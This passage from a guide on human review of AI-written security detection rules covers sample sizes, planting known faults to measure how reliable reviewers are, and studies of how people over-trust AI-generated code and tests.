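(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 clean checks the limit is 3/60, or 5%, so a collection of 1,000 rules could still contain about 50 defective ones. The limit is 10% after 30 clean checks and 1% after 300. The size of the collection hardly affects the limit unless the sample is a large part of it. If the reviewer finds one defective rule among the 60, the limit rises to about 8%.

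A small sample is much better at revealing a serious problem than at ruling out a minor one. In the earlier Bayes example, about a quarter of the rules that passed the agent's own tests were defective, no matter how many tests they passed. A random sample of ten of those rules would include at least one defective rule about 95% of the time. Ten careful checks are a good start for a team that has never reviewed rules that passed their tests.

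The limit applies only to rules that could have been selected. A program should therefore draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that nobody can prepare the chosen rules. An agent with a new model or new instructions may make different mistakes, which the old sample doesn't measure.

The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect. If the reviewer recognises only a share `s` of them, the limit becomes approximately:

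```
p ≈ 3 / (n × s)
```

With `s` at 50%, 60 clean checks are consistent with a defect rate of up to 10%, and the reviewer would need 120 to lower that limit to 5%. A reviewer who reads only the rule and the passing test result might recognise almost no shared assumptions, in which case even a thousand clean checks would be very little evidence that the defect rate is low.

### Planting faulty rules

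A team can estimate `s` the same way it would check a validating agent, by slipping known faulty rules and some sound ones into the reviewer's queue. Each faulty rule needs a passing test, or the reviewer will catch it from the test result. A colleague can make such a rule by taking a sound one, changing a fact such as the format of `Image`, and changing the test event to match. The colleague should also keep a list of the faulty rules so that none go live.

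If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults (70%), the limit after 60 clean checks is about 7%. But 20 faults give only a rough estimate of `s`, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. At 46%, the limit would be about 11%.

The 20 faults also have to differ from one another. If all of them are missing paths, a reviewer who knows about paths will catch every one, and the team will have learned about only one kind of mistake. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, had a similar problem when testing AI code reviewers on planted defects. One arrangement found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, which looked like a clear difference (p = 0.017), but the 24 runs were three repeats of the same eight cases. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

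Planted faults probably make reviewers look better than they are. Whoever plants a fault has to know about it, so planted faults won't include mistakes that the whole team would overlook. Rules that passed the agent's own tests but later failed on a held-out attack are a better source of test cases, because nobody on the team designed their faults. Reviewers may also look harder during an announced trial, which is a reason to keep planting a few faults all year.

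### Which rules to sample

With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on rules that are probably fine. They can instead concentrate on rules that are more likely to be wrong, or whose failure would do the most harm.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 rules, 200 have only composed events as evidence, and 30% of those are defective. The other 800 have fired on an executed attack, and 5% of those are defective. In total, 100 rules, or 10%, are defective. If the reviewer recognises every defect, checking 60 rules chosen at random from the whole collection would find six defective ones on average, while checking 60 chosen at random from the 200 would find 18.

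Concentrating the checks finds more faults, but the resulting 30% is not the defect rate of the whole collection. To find faults and also estimate the overall rate, the team can check 30 rules from each group, which would find ten or eleven defective rules on average. Weighting each group's defect rate by its share of the collection would then give an overall rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Some random checks are worth keeping even if the team cares only about finding faults, because the grouping can be wrong. An agent might have labelled a composed event as a recording, and a reviewer who looks only at rules labelled "composed" would miss that event.

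Someone should check a rule individually when missing an attack would do serious harm. For example, if only one rule watches the emergency administrator account, someone should check it every time it changes, because an average across the collection doesn't show whether that rule works. Nebulock's tool can help identify such rules because its coverage report separates attack techniques that several reviewed rules cover from those that depend on a single rule or on unverified inferences.

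### How well people review AI-written work

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how often people catch faulty detection rules. In the closest study, Bulut and colleagues had security practitioners rate 22 AI-written rules from 0 to 10 for how much work each would need to match the human original. The ratings agreed fairly well with an automatic score (a correlation of 0.64), but they measure repair effort and don't show whether the practitioners would have noticed a fault without the original for comparison.

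The most relevant experiment concerns assertions, which specify a software test's expected results. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was right. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident about both. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better.

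One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept the repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it gave [1, 1] as the expected result instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

Kaufman and colleagues told these programmers to assume that the function itself was correct, so they could check the assertion against something reliable, which a reviewer of detection rules often can't do. They still accepted half of the incorrect assertions. But they had to work through logic, whereas comparing `Image` in a test event with `Image` in a real record mostly requires looking at the two values. In a follow-up, ten other programmers described their thinking aloud, and the easier assertions tended to be those they could compare piece by piece with the function. Reviewers who follow the checklist might therefore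 do better than 49%, but the only way to find out is to test them with planted faults.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment describing them, but the programmers were no more accurate with comments than without. Comments that left something out made them more confident, and they were less accurate with these than with exact comments. An agent's summary of its own testing could easily have the same effect, because it would leave out any assumption the agent never noticed.

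People also tend to overlook problems that an automated aid doesn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this research before testing language models for the same tendency. It reports that people rely less on an aid if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A team could therefore hide the test result until the reviewer has answered the four questions.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. Those who started from a review written by ChatGPT found more of the minor problems, but the number of serious problems found did not differ significantly. The model used is now old, so a current one might point reviewers to more of the serious problems.

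Being told that a model wrote the code may not make people read it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it labelled as written by a model. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex parts, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They also cite an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the code. If an agent wrote both a detection rule and its tests, reviewers who did the same would focus on the tests, which are the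 evidence most likely to be circular.

Reviewers may become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward all changes.

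Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But a drop in comments may not mean that reviewers looked less closely, since better code would also give them less to comment on and more to approve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Their suggested precautions, such as rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals, make sense under either explanation. Planted faults could help distinguish habituation from better code, because a reviewer who had stopped looking would start to miss them.

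Practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts, ranked over-reliance on models above hallucination as a concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The paper calls for experiments that compare analysts working under time pressure with and without a model's help. Until someone runs them, the evidence about security work is mostly opinion.

### When agents write rules by the hundred

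*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' work is unworkable. Agents' output grows each year while reviewers' output does not, so the review queue grows until it limits how fast all other work can move. Reviewers then approve changes because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny would take too much effort. On this view, the company loses the agents' speed and gains no assurance.

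There is evidence for the first half of this argument. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. The developers reported that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on reviewers, and those who used AI to help them review had no less difficulty keeping up. Each review may also take more work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people in 300 open-source projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. Detection engineering is heading the same way. Mitiga's FORGE has produced more than 1,000 rules, and a person has to approve each one.

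The second half of the argument is right about one kind of review. A person who reads the `forfiles` rule and sees two passed tests provides almost no assurance, and reading a thousand rules that way would provide no more. That is a reason to change what the person examines. Handing the approval to another agent would still leave it unclear where the test record came from.

Checking the evidence for a sample of rules also takes less time than reading every rule. Suppose reading a rule takes 15 minutes and answering the four questions about it takes 45 (both figures are invented). Reading 1,000 rules would take 250 hours, and checking the evidence for 60 would take 45 hours. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. At ten hours a week, one person would need 25 weeks to read all the rules, or four and a half weeks to check the sample.

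The sample leaves 940 rules unchecked, but it can still lead to corrections in them, because an agent that makes a mistake about a log field in one rule will probably repeat it in others. Once a reviewer has found the rule that compares `Image` with a bare name, a text search can list every other rule that compares `Image` with a value containing no backslash. The team can then add a sample Sysmon record to the agent's instructions to help keep the mistake out of later rules.

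The agent can also do some of the preparation. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated moving work from reviewers back to authors among the most helpful strategies. For detection rules, that could mean rejecting any submission without the command that produced each test record and a query that retrieves a comparable real one. The reviewer would still run the query, but wouldn't have to write it. This may help reviewers catch errors as well as save them time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people's tendency to accept wrong answers from an AI changed with how much effort checking took, and it argues that telling reviewers to be more careful is no substitute for making the check easier.

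Sampling has a drawback if it means that people rarely review anything. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws a theory from practitioners' published comments, proposes that shallow review erodes the skill that later reviews depend on. This hypothesis is based on opinions, but a team that keeps planting faults can test it on its own staff by checking whether reviewers catch fewer of them each year.
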